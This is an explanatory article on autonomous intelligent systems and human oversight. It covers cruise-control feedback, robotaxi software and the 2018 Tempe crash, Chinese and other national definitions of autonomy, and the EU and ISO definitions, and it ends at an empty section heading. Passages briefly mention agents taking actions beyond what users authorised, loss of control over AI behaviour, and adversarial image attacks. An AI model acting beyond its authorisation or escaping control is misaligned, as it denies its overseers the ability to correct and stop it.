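# Autonomous intelligent systems and autonomous control: scope, human oversight and safety

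## Handing control to a machine: the basic ideas

Autonomous intelligent systems are machines and computer programs that perceive their surroundings, decide what to do and act for long stretches without a person directing each step. They include robotaxis, drones, the controllers that run parts of a chemical plant, and software agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. The term has had official standing since 2017, when the Chinese government made such systems a focus of its national AI plan. The engineering behind them is older than the term and draws on control theory, the study of how to keep a machine on target as conditions change, and more recently on machine learning.

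Handing control to a machine raises three questions. What counts as an autonomous system? What must people still do, such as approving actions, watching, or taking over when something goes wrong? And how can anyone know the system is safe when nobody can test it in every situation it will meet? The answers depend on which decisions people have handed over. Cruise control in a car takes over only one, so it is a good place to start.

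### The feedback loop

Cruise control holds a car at a speed the driver has chosen. Chrysler brought it to market in 1958 as an option on the Imperial, according to Caltech's teaching page *Cruise control*. It has the same parts as every feedback loop, which the University of Illinois' *Introduction to Control*, a lecture for engineering students, describes in turn. The car is the process, the thing under control. A sensor at the wheels measures its speed. A controller, here a short program on a small computer, compares the measured speed with the target. An actuator, here a motor that opens the throttle, carries out the correction.

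Suppose the target speed is 100 km/h and the sensor reads 94. The controller subtracts and gets an error of 6 km/h. A simple rule might open the throttle 2 percentage points beyond its normal cruising setting for every km/h of error, so the controller adds 12 points. Once the car has sped up to 97 km/h, the error is 3 km/h and the correction drops to 6 points. The loop keeps running, and the correction shrinks toward zero as the car nears 100 km/h.

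This rule has a flaw that shows up on hills. If a slope takes 12 extra points of throttle just to hold a steady speed, the car stays at 94: an error of 6 produces 12 points, 12 points keep the car where it is, and nothing changes. Designers therefore add a second term, which accumulates the error over time:

u(t) = kₚ · e(t) + kᵢ · ∫ e(τ) dτ

Here u is the correction to the throttle, e is the error, and the two constants set how strongly the controller reacts to the present error and the accumulated error. While the car stays at 94, the accumulated error keeps growing, so the throttle keeps opening. The car settles only when the error is zero and the second term alone supplies the 12 points.

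The controller does this without any information about the hill. The alternative, open-loop control, uses a throttle setting worked out in advance and never adjusts it. According to the Illinois lecture, this falls short because the designer does not know how many passengers the car will carry, how steep the road will be or how hard the wind will blow. Feedback makes up for much of this missing information. In Caltech's simulation, the car reached its new speed in about five seconds even when its mass varied by a factor of three. Feedback can also make control worse, since a controller that reacts too strongly, or to old measurements, will overshoot and then overcorrect.

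With basic cruise control, the driver hands over only the decision of how far to press the accelerator. The driver still chooses the speed, steers, and brakes for a lorry ahead. The system measures only the car's own speed, so it would hold 100 km/h straight into that lorry.

### Perceiving, predicting and planning

*Closed-Loop Control Systems*, from a Runestone Academy robotics textbook, describes cruise control as a cycle of sensing, planning and acting. Autonomous systems follow the same cycle, here called perceive, decide, act, but each step involves far more. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes classical driving software as a chain of perception, prediction, planning and control, in which each stage feeds the next.

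Perception software turns raw sensor readings into an account of what is around the vehicle, and so takes over from the driver the judgement of what is there and whether it matters. The robotaxi company Waymo combines cameras, which can read traffic lights; radar, which measures distance and speed and works in rain and fog; and lidar, which times the reflections of laser pulses to build a three-dimensional picture. The software has to pick out pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and roadworks from this data. This is difficult because a street is an open world, the term used in the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a US expert committee, for a setting where new obstacles turn up and behave in new ways. In a closed world, by contrast, engineers have mapped and modelled everything the system can meet.

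After detecting objects, the next task the driver hands to the machine is predicting where each one will be over the next several seconds. The car needs these predictions because at 50 km/h it covers 14 metres every second. Waymo's software generates many possible paths for each road user and accounts for differences in how cyclists and cars move. A human driver makes the same kind of guess about a child standing at the kerb.

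Planning then selects a path and a speed. A control layer converts the plan into steering, throttle and braking, using something much like the cruise-control loop. The driver sets the target in cruise control, but in a robotaxi the planner continually sets a new one and the passenger supplies only a destination. Nobody in the car now decides how fast to go, when to give way or how much room to leave a cyclist.

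A crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows how much each step depends on the one before it. A test car running Uber's driving software struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data.

| Seconds before impact | Perception: what is it? | Prediction: where will it go? | Planning: what should the car do? |
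|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | No predicted path | Continue |
| 5.2 | An unknown object | Nowhere; it is static | Continue |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between static and moving along the next lane | Continue |
| 2.6 | A bicycle | Nowhere; it is static | Continue |
| 2.5 | A bicycle | Along the next lane | Continue |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Nowhere; it is static | Steer around it |
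| 1.2 | A bicycle | Into the car's path | Too late to steer around; hold back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | A bicycle | Into the car's path | Slow down gradually and sound an alert |

The sensors detected the woman in good time. But the software predicted an object's movement from its type and earlier positions, and it discarded those positions whenever the type changed. Because it kept reclassifying her, it never detected that she was steadily crossing the road. Its designers had also made no provision for people who cross away from a crosswalk. The planner therefore worked from incorrect information until 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, only braking harder than the design allowed could have prevented the collision, and Uber had built in a one-second delay to avoid violent braking at false alarms. The company relied on the test operator behind the wheel to intervene. She began to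 steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The car recorded no sensor or system failure during the trip. Uber later changed the software so that it keeps an object's history when its label changes, and so that it brakes to soften a crash it cannot avoid.

### Learned components

Engineers can write rules for each of these steps by hand, and for years they wrote many. Nebot and Berrio Perez explain that the number of possible traffic situations has no practical limit, and that engineers can spend years adding rules for rare cases that human drivers handle without much thought. Researchers call these rare cases the long tail.

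A learned component gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules written by an engineer. In the most common method, developers collect images and label each one, for example as "pedestrian". They feed the images to a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. An algorithm measures the error between the network's outputs and the labels, then adjusts the numbers to reduce it. After enough rounds, the network can label most images correctly, even ones that were not in its training data.

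Developers can train driving behaviour as well as perception. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe two stages. In the first, imitation learning, the network learns from recordings to copy how human drivers used the wheel and pedals. This works well in ordinary traffic but poorly in situations that are rare in the recordings. In the second, reinforcement learning, the network tries out actions, often in simulation, and a scoring rule rewards wide safety margins and smooth driving.

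Using a learned component takes a decision away from the engineer rather than the driver. A tester can check a conventional component against its written specification. For a learned component, as the National Academies point out, the specification is the set of training examples. Someone at the company chooses which pictures of bicycles to include, but nobody defines what counts as a bicycle, so the company has a much vaguer kind of control.

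A National Academies committee treats several weaknesses of learned components as inherent to the technique. Learned components make errors at a statistical rate. They are unreliable on inputs unlike their training data, and they have trouble detecting such inputs. Their inner workings are too opaque for an engineer to inspect for gaps. To show the size of the problem, the committee compares the 97 percent accuracy of a leading image classifier with an error rate of one in a billion, a common baseline for safety-critical systems. The classifier's 3 percent error rate is about thirty million times higher. The comparison is loose, because one figure counts mislabelled photographs and the other counts failures of a whole system, but no plausible correction would close the gap. The committee concludes that designers must build a system more dependable than its learned parts, for instance by adding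 radar and lidar to compensate when a camera-based classifier fails.

Developers disagree about how much of the chain should be learned. In an end-to-end design, one network turns sensor data into steering and acceleration. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that Tesla moved to this design in 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, replacing thousands of lines of hand-written code. In their view, early evidence suggests that such networks handle rare situations better. However, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, applies the term "end-to-end" to systems that keep plenty of internal structure, as long as developers train the parts together toward the final driving behaviour.

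Waymo has also moved toward fewer and larger learned models, but it rejects relying on a single network because, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), it is hard to understand how such a network arrives at its decisions. The company's cars have a separate layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) adds that the company's main model still produces explicit objects and road features, which other software can check. It also gives the example of a vehicle on fire ahead with a clear lane beside it. A purely geometric check would let the car drive past, whereas a learned model with broad general knowledge can prompt it to turn around.

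These are a company's descriptions of its own product, so we can't tell from them which design is safer. But the Tempe crash supports the worry about opacity. Investigators could trace the error from label to predicted path to plan because Uber's software recorded each of them separately. A single network that turns pixels directly into steering leaves no such record unless its designers build one in.

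Software agents go through the same cycle. An agent that repairs a program reads the code and the error messages, chooses a next step, runs a command, and reads the result. A language model, which is a learned component, usually makes most of the decisions. The person states the goal, and the software chooses the steps.

### Hazard, risk, safety and security

Engineers distinguish between these words, though they overlap in everyday speech. Most of the engineering definitions derive from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft safety standards, published by the two main international standards bodies.

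A hazard is a potential source of harm, where harm means injury to people or damage to property or the environment. A two-tonne car moving at 50 km/h near pedestrians is a hazard, whether a person or a machine is driving.

Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The same car poses little risk on an empty test track and much more outside a school at the end of the day, because more people are exposed to the same hazard. The probability also depends on how often something goes wrong and on the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm when it does, for example by emergency braking.

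The guide defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable" and warns that the public often takes it to mean the absence of risk. People call commercial flying safe, for example, although it carries some risk. The National Academies cite a fatality risk for jet aircraft of 0.11 per million flights in 2022, so a person who flew every day could expect to go about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. What counts as tolerable depends on a society's values and changes over time. The Wright brothers accepted dangers that no airline passenger would. Engineers can therefore estimate a risk, but they cannot decide on their own whether it is low enough.

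*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) distinguishes safety, which is protection from unintentional harm, from security, which is protection from deliberate attack. The National Academies reproduce a well-known case in which researchers altered a photograph of a school bus too slightly for the human eye to detect, and an image classifier labelled the bus an ostrich. A mistake of that kind is a safety problem if glare or dirt on a lens causes it, and a security problem if an attacker does. Figures on how often errors occur by chance are much less reassuring when there is an attacker, because someone who knows how to produce an error that would occur by accident once in a billion images can produce it every time.

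## What national AI plans mean by autonomous intelligent systems

On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, released the plan that gave autonomous intelligent systems their official standing, *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017). The plan does not define these systems. Comparing the Chinese text with DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), an English version by four China specialists, helps show what the drafters meant, because the two differ at several important points.

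The State Council uses both key terms near the start, in neighbouring sentences, and does not go on to explain either. The first sentence lists deep learning, integration across fields, collaboration between people and machines, swarm intelligence (large groups pooling their work, often over the internet), and "autonomous control" as traits of the new AI. The second names the focuses of development as learning from big data, processing across media such as text and images, intelligence that combines people and machines, swarm intelligence again, and "autonomous intelligent systems".

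### The scope in the plan's three boxes

The plan has three boxes of research topics, which cover basic theory, shared technologies and support platforms. The first five theories in Box 1 follow the same order as the five focuses, so the fifth, on autonomous coordination, control and decision-making, must be the theory of autonomous intelligent systems. The boxes call these "autonomous unmanned systems". In the chapter around Box 1, the State Council combines the two names as "autonomous intelligent unmanned systems", which suggests they refer to the same subject. DigiChina's English translation loses this connection by splitting the phrase into "autonomous intelligence and unmanned systems".

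Box 1 calls for research on how unmanned systems can sense and interact together, how to coordinate their control and choose good actions, and how people, machines and objects can work together using shared knowledge. For example, three drones searching a hillside for a lost walker would have to combine their camera images, divide up the ground, divide it again when one drone's battery runs low, and take instructions from the rescue team.

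Box 2 turns to technology and is where the list of machines appears:

- drones that control themselves
- self-driving cars, ships and trains
- service, space, marine and polar robots
- unmanned workshops and intelligent factories
- robots and mechanical arms that find their way and recognise objects by computer vision

Box 3 adds the platforms for building and testing most of the same machines.

The English version is misleading about the first two entries. In Chinese, the State Council uses "autonomous control" for drones and "automatic driving" for cars, ships and rail. DigiChina's Box 2 has "unmanned autonomous control intelligent technology for automobiles, ships, traffic", which omits the drones and applies their term to cars. The Chinese word for a drone literally means "unmanned machine", which probably explains the slip. "Automatic driving" is the plan's usual name for self-driving,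 so the difference between the two Chinese terms is not evidence of a deeper distinction.

*Current Trends in the Development of Intelligent Unmanned Autonomous Systems* (2017), a review by Zhang Tao and colleagues published some months before the plan, divided the field into AI technologies, unmanned vehicles, drones, service robots, space robots, marine robots, and unmanned workshops or intelligent plants. The State Council's list is nearly the same, with ships, trains and polar robots added. The drafters seem to have adopted the categories of an existing research field, which may be why they saw no need for a definition.

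Everything on the list moves, handles objects or runs a physical site. The plan also promotes software that helps make decisions, but under other headings. Examples include decision engines for government, warning systems for financial risk and tools for courts. On this reading, the term "autonomous intelligent system" covered robotaxis in 2017 but not programs that traded shares by themselves.

The plan also treats research that keeps a person closely involved as a separate branch. Under "hybrid enhanced intelligence" the State Council lists a "human-in-the-loop" driving system, technology for people and machines to share the driving, and a platform to support the safe running of nuclear power stations. The separation isn't complete, since the theory of coordination in Box 1 also includes people. But the plan presents human involvement mainly as another way to build intelligent systems,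 and much less as a requirement for autonomous ones.

The plan does not name autonomous weapons but leaves room for them. It calls for AI to support military command, war-gaming and defence equipment, and for military and civilian users to share all the research platforms, including the one for unmanned systems.

### Targets and safety language

The State Council's plan set goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030. By 2020, China was to make "important progress" in autonomous intelligent systems, among other areas, and build a core AI industry worth more than 150 billion yuan. The 2025 goals included AI that can learn autonomously and the ability to assess and control AI's safety. By 2030, China was to achieve major breakthroughs in autonomous intelligence, become the world's primary centre of AI innovation, and have a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The plan gives no way to check whether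 the autonomy goals have been met, unlike the industry figures, which anyone can check against a definition of the industry.

In December 2017, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology set more concrete targets in a three-year action plan, available in English as DigiChina's *Translation* (2018). By 2020 the ministry wanted a computing platform for cars that could support highly autonomous driving, and service robots in more than twenty demonstration uses. Consumer drones were to sense obstacles in every direction, stay out of controlled airspace automatically, and have stabilising mounts accurate to 0.005 degrees. Mount accuracy has little to do with autonomy. The airspace target is more relevant because it builds the limit into the drone and does not depend on the operator knowing or respecting the rule.

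The best-known safety phrase in the 2017 plan is the promise to ensure the "safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI". In the Chinese sentence, these adjectives describe how AI as a whole develops. They concern the government's ability to keep the technology on course and do not promise that someone can stop each robot. The word for "safe", *anquan*, covers both safety and security. DigiChina translates it as "safe" here and as "secure" where the State Council wants applications to be "secure and controllable". Only the context can show whether a Chinese official means protection from accidents, from attackers or, as is often the case, from both.

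The plan is more specific about what should happen after something goes wrong. The State Council asks for a system of traceability and accountability, and for research into civil and criminal liability. Traceability here means being able to reconstruct what a system did and who was responsible, as US investigators did with the logs from Uber's test car in Tempe. Regulators are to hold designers accountable and supervise how people use the products. The plan gives priority to safety rules for self-driving vehicles and service robots because they are closest to practical use.

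The State Council wants the law to clarify AI's "legal subject", the term for a party that can hold rights and duties, but the request is ambiguous. It could mean deciding whether the manufacturer, the owner or the user is responsible for a machine, or it could leave room for treating the machine itself as such a party. DigiChina's translation, "main body of AI", omits the word "legal", so the ambiguity is lost.

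The plan does not specify who must approve, watch or interrupt an autonomous machine while it is working. Its research topics for autonomous systems cover perception, navigation, coordination and control. Safety testing comes under a separate platform for algorithms in general. The State Council says it is worried about employment in the near term and social ethics in the long term.

### The two meanings of *zizhu*

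The Chinese word behind "autonomous" is *zizhu* (自主), written with the characters for "self" and "master". It can describe a machine that acts without someone directing it, or technology that a country developed itself and does not depend on foreigners for. The 2017 plan uses both senses. In "autonomous intelligent systems", the word describes the machine. In a passage on vehicles, the State Council calls for a *zizhu* platform for automatic driving that belongs to China, and DigiChina correctly translates the word as "indigenous". A different word in that phrase expresses the idea of self-driving.

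Box 3 shows how easily translation can mix up the senses of *zizhu*. DigiChina translates the word as "independent" in "independent unmanned systems" and "independent control of unmanned aerial vehicles", but as "autonomous" elsewhere. A reader of the English alone could easily think that the State Council wanted drones made without foreign parts.

The confusion does most damage with three short phrases that look alike in English:

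| Chinese phrase | Usual English | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| *zizhu caokong* (自主操控) | Autonomous control | A machine operates itself without a person directing each step |
| *anquan kekong* (安全可控) | Safe, or secure, and controllable | People keep a technology and its effects within limits |
| *zizhu kekong* (自主可控) | Indigenous and controllable | A country can build and maintain a technology without relying on foreign suppliers |

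The trait in the 2017 plan is *zizhu caokong* (autonomous control). The plan does not use the term *zizhu kekong* (indigenous and controllable), which is easily confused with it because the two share their first word and both end in an idea of control. A drone that flies itself on imported chips has autonomous control but is not indigenous and controllable. A drone made entirely of Chinese parts is indigenous and controllable even if it has no autonomy and a pilot steers it throughout. Translating *zizhu kekong* as "autonomous and controllable" makes it sound like a rule about human oversight of machines, when it is about supply chains.

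The English phrase "autonomous control" can also mislead, because control engineers use it to mean keeping a process on its goal without outside help, despite large uncertainties and partial failures. *Caokong* is a looser word, closer to "operating" or "handling", and the State Council sets no such standard. In the plan, the phrase means roughly that machines will increasingly operate themselves.

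### From unmanned machines to software agents

Chinese policy uses another name for software programs that act by themselves. DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2025) sorts the Chinese terms for an AI agent into two families. One uses *daili*, a representative or proxy, which implies that the agent acts for somebody. The other stresses independence and includes *zizhu zhinengti* ("autonomous intelligent entity") and its shorter form, *zhinengti*. Usage was still unsettled in 2025, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank, used both families in its reports. National policy has since favoured *zhinengti*, which does not imply that the agent acts for somebody.

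The State Council's *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), known as the AI Plus policy, instructs ministries and provinces on spreading AI through the economy. Issued in August 2025, it sets a target of more than 70 percent adoption by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030, for "new-generation smart terminals, agents and other applications". These targets are a poor measure of delegated control. Smart terminals include phones and in-car screens, so China could reach 70 percent largely through devices that decide very little.

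AI Plus also affects the factories that the 2017 plan wanted to run without workers. Eight central bodies, led by the industry ministry, completed a follow-up manufacturing policy in December 2025. CSET, which translated the policy as *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, notes its emphasis on agents across many industries. The newer policy adds software that plans and carries out tasks to the machines in the 2017 plan's unmanned workshops.

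China's internet regulator, economic planning commission and industry ministry defined agents in a joint policy issued on 8 May 2026. As translated by Sinocism, a newsletter on China, the policy defines them as intelligent systems that can perceive, remember, make decisions, interact and carry out tasks autonomously. The definition does not require a physical body or the absence of a driver, so a program that books travel meets it. Read literally, it also covers robotaxis.

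The definition is also broad because it uses *zizhu* without explaining it and does not mention a goal, a degree of independence or conditions that designers failed to foresee. It therefore does not distinguish a system that chooses its own steps from one that follows a script with a few branches. Regulators seem to have mostly software in mind. The examples in the *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, are phone assistants, helpers built into devices, and agents in the cloud. The Q&A attributes the risks to high autonomy and extensive permissions, and lists leaks of private data, actions beyond what the user authorised, and loss of control over behaviour.

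These worries are more specific than those of 2017, and so are the safeguards. According to the full English text in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, the ministries want tools that can detect, interrupt, block and reverse an agent's improper actions. They also want verifiable records of what agents do in important settings, possibly kept on a blockchain, which would apply the earlier demand for traceability to individual actions. Agents in sensitive sectors may face registration, testing and recalls, whereas those for office work and entertainment rely mainly on self-assessment and platform rules. The policy divides decisions by how much an agent may do alone and leaves the final say with the user. Its use of authorisation restores the idea of a represented person, which the term *zhinengti* had lost.

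The other sense of *zizhu* also appears in this policy. Geopolitechs describes the policy's support for open-source chips and domestic operating systems as "indigenous controllability". The ministries therefore want agents that act by themselves, users who can overrule them, and a technology base that foreign suppliers cannot cut off. These aims are separate, so progress on domestic chips will not make an agent easier to stop.

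TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) brought software and machines together in one document about risk. TC260 is a national committee on cybersecurity standards, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls China's most influential AI standards body. It released the framework on 14 September 2026 under the guidance of the internet regulator, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The preface describes AI moving from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and warns that risks in cyberspace are spreading into the physical world. The longest of the framework's three appendices covers risk management for agents.

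The framework lists the risks of agents separately from those of embodied AI (AI with a physical body, such as a robot). Wen Yuheng, a specialist in AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained the reason in an interview for CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Wen argued that in the internet age people mostly projected real-world behaviour and information into virtual space, whereas what agents do in virtual space now has effects outside it. For example, an agent without a body can stop a pump if it has access to a factory's controls. If that is right, the 2017 boundary around machines with bodies was a poor guide to where harm can occur, even if it described the research of the time well.

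In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), an English account of the same interview, Wen calls the framework a benchmark that regulators may follow when they supervise companies. Its treatment of agents could therefore matter a good deal in practice, although the framework is not legally binding.

Chinese opinion is divided on how much to worry. Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts consider the fears overstated because catastrophic scenarios assume agents with unlimited resources and permissions, whereas people can restrict computing power, cap spending, withhold access and shut systems down. The standards committee is more cautious. In its preface, it points to AI that improves itself and asks whether the speed and direction of progress could escape human prediction and control, and one of its five principles is about preventing loss of control.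 The experts' argument holds only if someone sets those limits and the limits work. AI Plus demands rapid adoption, which gives companies a reason to grant agents broad permissions.

### How other countries draw the boundary

In the 2010s, European experts also thought of autonomous systems mainly as machines. Britain's strategy *RAS 2020* (2014), by industrial and academic specialists with backing from the national innovation agency, describes robotics and autonomous systems as tools that can perceive their environment, reason about events, make or revise plans and control their actions. It was a strategy for industrial growth and focused on tools that do useful work in the physical world.

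Germany produced the clearest definition of the period. An expert forum advising the federal government looked at industrial production, road and rail traffic, smart homes, and places dangerous to people. In *Autonome Systeme* (2017), it called a system autonomous if it can reach a given goal independently, adapting to the situation, without human control or detailed programming. Unlike the Chinese definition of 2026, this excludes a welding robot that repeats a programmed movement, even if nobody stands near it, because the robot does not adapt. The words "given goal" also mean that people still choose the goal.

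American plans cover autonomous systems as part of AI in general. The *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, which the White House updated in 2023, includes human-AI collaboration and the safety and security of AI systems among its research priorities. The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) mentions self-driving cars, autonomous drones and robots as products that American industry should build. It also proposes a virtual proving ground for AI and autonomous systems at the Defense Department, so it covers both civilian and military autonomy, as China's plan does.

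More recent laws include autonomy in their definition of AI. Under the European Union's AI Act (2024), an AI system is a machine-based system that works with "varying levels of autonomy" and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, has similar wording. Both laws cover software that has no physical body, but exclude systems used only for defence or national security.

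| Plan or law | Term | Systems covered | Software without a body? | Weapons? | Human oversight expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2017 plan | Autonomous intelligent systems; autonomous unmanned systems | Vehicles, drones, robots, unmanned factories | Not under this term | Not named; military use encouraged | Accountability and traceability; no rule for operation |
| China, 2026 agent policy | Agents (*zhinengti*) | Systems that perceive, remember, decide, interact and execute | Yes, the main concern | Not the subject | The user has the final say |
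| US, 2023 and 2025 plans | No single term | AI in general, including vehicles, drones and robots | Yes | Military systems included | Research on collaboration and control; no general duty |
| UK, 2014 strategy | Robotics and autonomous systems | Machines that perceive, plan and act | Not the focus | Not the focus | No binding requirement |
| Germany, 2017 forum | Autonomous systems | Production, traffic, homes, dangerous places | Not the focus | Not the focus | People set the goal |
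| EU, 2024 AI Act | AI system | Systems with varying levels of autonomy | Yes | Excluded if solely military | People must be able to oversee high-risk systems |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | AI system | Systems with varying levels of autonomy | Yes | Excluded if solely for defence | Human supervision of high-impact AI |

A blank in the oversight column does not mean that a country expects no oversight, since it may have separate rules for cars, aircraft or weapons. The documents also have different purposes. The European and Korean texts are laws that impose duties, the British and German ones are advice on where to invest, and the Chinese plan of 2017 is a programme for research and industry.

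In the scope columns, the three documents from 2014 to 2017 concentrate on machines, while the Chinese agent policy and the European and Korean laws all cover software without a body. The broader scope is less precise. "Varying levels of autonomy" covers nearly everything from a photo-sorting program to a robotaxi, so under those laws, a regulator can learn very little from the word "autonomous" about how many decisions people have given up.

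## Autonomy compared with automation, intelligence and agency

Regulators learn little from the word "autonomous", partly because people use it to mean three different things: independence from a human operator, the ability to cope with unforeseen situations, and freedom to choose goals. Standards bodies, lawmakers and engineers base their definitions on different meanings, so the same machine can count as autonomous under one definition and only automated under another.

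### Three abilities that come apart

*Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from bidt, a Bavarian institute for research on digital technology, describes an autonomous system as one that acts without human control and handles tasks so complex that nobody can program its behaviour for every situation in advance. It uses airbags and fire alarms as examples of systems that meet only the first condition. An airbag inflates in a fraction of a second without human input, but it does only one thing, in response to one kind of signal.

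A system can have that ability to cope and still have little independence. NASA's early Mars rovers could make some decisions by themselves, but failure would have been so costly that a large team of engineers managed them closely. *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) uses the rovers to distinguish self-sufficiency, a machine's capability to take care of itself, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. NASA limited the rovers' self-directedness without changing what they could do. A company does the same when it requires an employee to approve every command before a capable software agent can run it.

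Freedom to choose goals is also separate from independence and from the ability to handle unexpected conditions. A laboratory program that picked its own research questions but needed a scientist's agreement to run an experiment would choose goals without being independent. A cleaning robot that picked a room at random each morning and then got stuck on the first rug would choose its goal, in a limited sense, but could not handle a simple obstacle. A robotaxi drives without a driver through unscripted traffic, but the passenger chooses the destination.

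Philosophers tend to reserve the word "autonomy" for choosing goals. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) traces it to the Greek *autonomia*, giving oneself the law. Gransche, in *Normgiving Technology*, argues that machines are autonomous only metaphorically, because machines, unlike people, cannot submit to laws they have given themselves. According to *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute* (2007), some computer scientists use the word to mean that a program generates its own goals, while others use it to mean that the program does not depend on anyone else.

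### The ISO definition: changing the goal

The main international vocabulary for AI, ISO/IEC 22989, *Information technology* (2022), is closest to the philosophers' usage. It defines an autonomous system as one that is "capable of modifying its intended domain of use or goal" and can do so "without external intervention, control or oversight". Its definition of an automated system is much easier to meet, requiring only that the system, "under specified conditions, functions without human intervention".

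Under this definition, a robotaxi is automated, however well it drives. It would become autonomous if it could decide by itself to leave its approved streets or to deliver parcels instead of passengers, and its operator would treat either as a serious fault. The definition therefore excludes nearly everything that companies sell as autonomous, and the behaviour it includes is close to loss of control.

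As bidt points out, ISO/IEC's definition contradicts several others in which people set the goal. One is the German expert forum's 2017 definition. Another comes from NIST, the US standards institute, whose framework for unmanned systems describes a machine's ability to achieve goals assigned by its operators or another system.

ISO/IEC also defines heteronomy, the condition of a system operating under the constraint of outside intervention, control or oversight. A thermostat in an empty house seems to be neither autonomous nor heteronomous, because it cannot change its goal and nobody is overseeing it. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) avoids this problem by extending heteronomy to cover everything from direct control to no external control. A driverless car with nobody watching it then counts as heteronomous, which is consistent but far from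 ordinary usage.

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a paper on general-purpose AI, gives the ISO/IEC definition as an example of defining autonomy by the absence of human oversight, but this overlooks the part about goals. The description fits the aviation glossary from BSI (2024), the British standards body, much better, because the glossary defines autonomy as a scale describing the level of human oversight and control. If an operator stops supervising a drone's delivery flight, the drone's autonomy rises on the BSI scale, but it is still not autonomous under the ISO/IEC definition because it cannot change its destination.

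### The EU definition: some independence, plus inference

The EU's AI Act defines an AI system partly by its "varying levels of autonomy". Under Article 3(1), a system also "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and its objectives may be explicit or implicit. The system must infer from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that can affect a physical or virtual environment. A similar note in ISO/IEC's definition of an AI system refers instead to "varying levels of automation".

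According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), the law requires an AI system to have some independence of action from human involvement. This excludes only systems that people operate entirely by hand. A program that produces a recommendation by itself is independent enough, even if a clerk types in the customer's details. Because this requirement is so easy to meet, autonomy does little to distinguish AI from other software.

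The EU's definition of an AI system has to rely mainly on inference to separate AI from other software. The European Commission excludes software that only follows rules written by people, such as a database that lists everyone who bought a product last month. It also excludes a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores positions by preset rules. Yet it includes early expert systems for medical diagnosis, which reason from knowledge that doctors supplied, and elsewhere it lists search among the AI techniques. A developer of rule-based software could find it hard to tell whether a product counts as an AI system. Conventus Law's *EU – Guidance On “AI systems”*, a commentary for lawyers, calls the definition opaque and complains that the guidelines make it even less clear. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

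Adaptiveness, which here means learning during use, is optional, so a robotaxi whose software stays the same between updates still qualifies. A system also does not have to choose its own goals. The closest idea to that is "implicit objectives", which the Commission uses to mean unstated goals that may arise from training data or from a system's interaction with its environment. For example, a recommendation program trained on clicks might come to favour alarming headlines. Nobody assigned that goal, but it would be odd to say that the program chose it.

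### Autonomous control: coping with failure

Control engineers set a different test for autonomy. *An Introduction to Autonomous Control Systems* (Antsaklis, Passino and Wang, 1990), which describes a controller for future space vehicles, requires an autonomous control system to perform well under significant uncertainty for extended periods and to compensate for failures without outside intervention. The controller has to detect a failure, identify the failed part and, if necessary, devise a new control rule while the vehicle keeps going.

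Ordinary cruise control shows how demanding autonomy is. It copes with hills and headwinds, but not with a faulty speed sensor. If the sensor jams at 94 km/h when the target is 100, the controller keeps registering an error of 6 km/h and opening the throttle, so the car speeds up far beyond the target. Antsaklis and colleagues say such fixed controllers have a low degree of autonomy because they tolerate a limited range of disturbances. At the other extreme, a fully autonomous controller might even repair its own hardware.

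Their design has three levels, which they illustrate with a pilot who wants to repair a satellite:

- **Management and organisation.** The top level communicates with the pilot. It checks whether the vehicle can do the job in its present condition, assigns robot A, and divides the repair into going to the satellite, opening the hatch and fixing the fault.
- **Coordination.** The middle level splits the journey into smaller steps, such as flying to a given point and manoeuvring around an obstacle, and selects stored control rules for each.
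- **Execution.** The lowest level carries out the movements, for instance ten metres forward and then 15 degrees to the right, using sensors and actuators in feedback loops.

Commands pass down through the levels and data about the results passes up. The higher levels plan further ahead, make decisions less often and work with coarser models. Conventional control mathematics is enough for the lowest levels, but the highest levels need methods from AI.

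The satellite example also shows that "choosing goals" is ambiguous. The pilot decides that the satellite needs repair, but the controller sets itself many smaller goals on the way, such as reaching a particular point in space, as any system that plans does. Antsaklis and colleagues leave the overall goal to people and recommend that people keep the power to override every autonomous function, so a controller can work without help and still have to obey people.

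### Intelligence and agency

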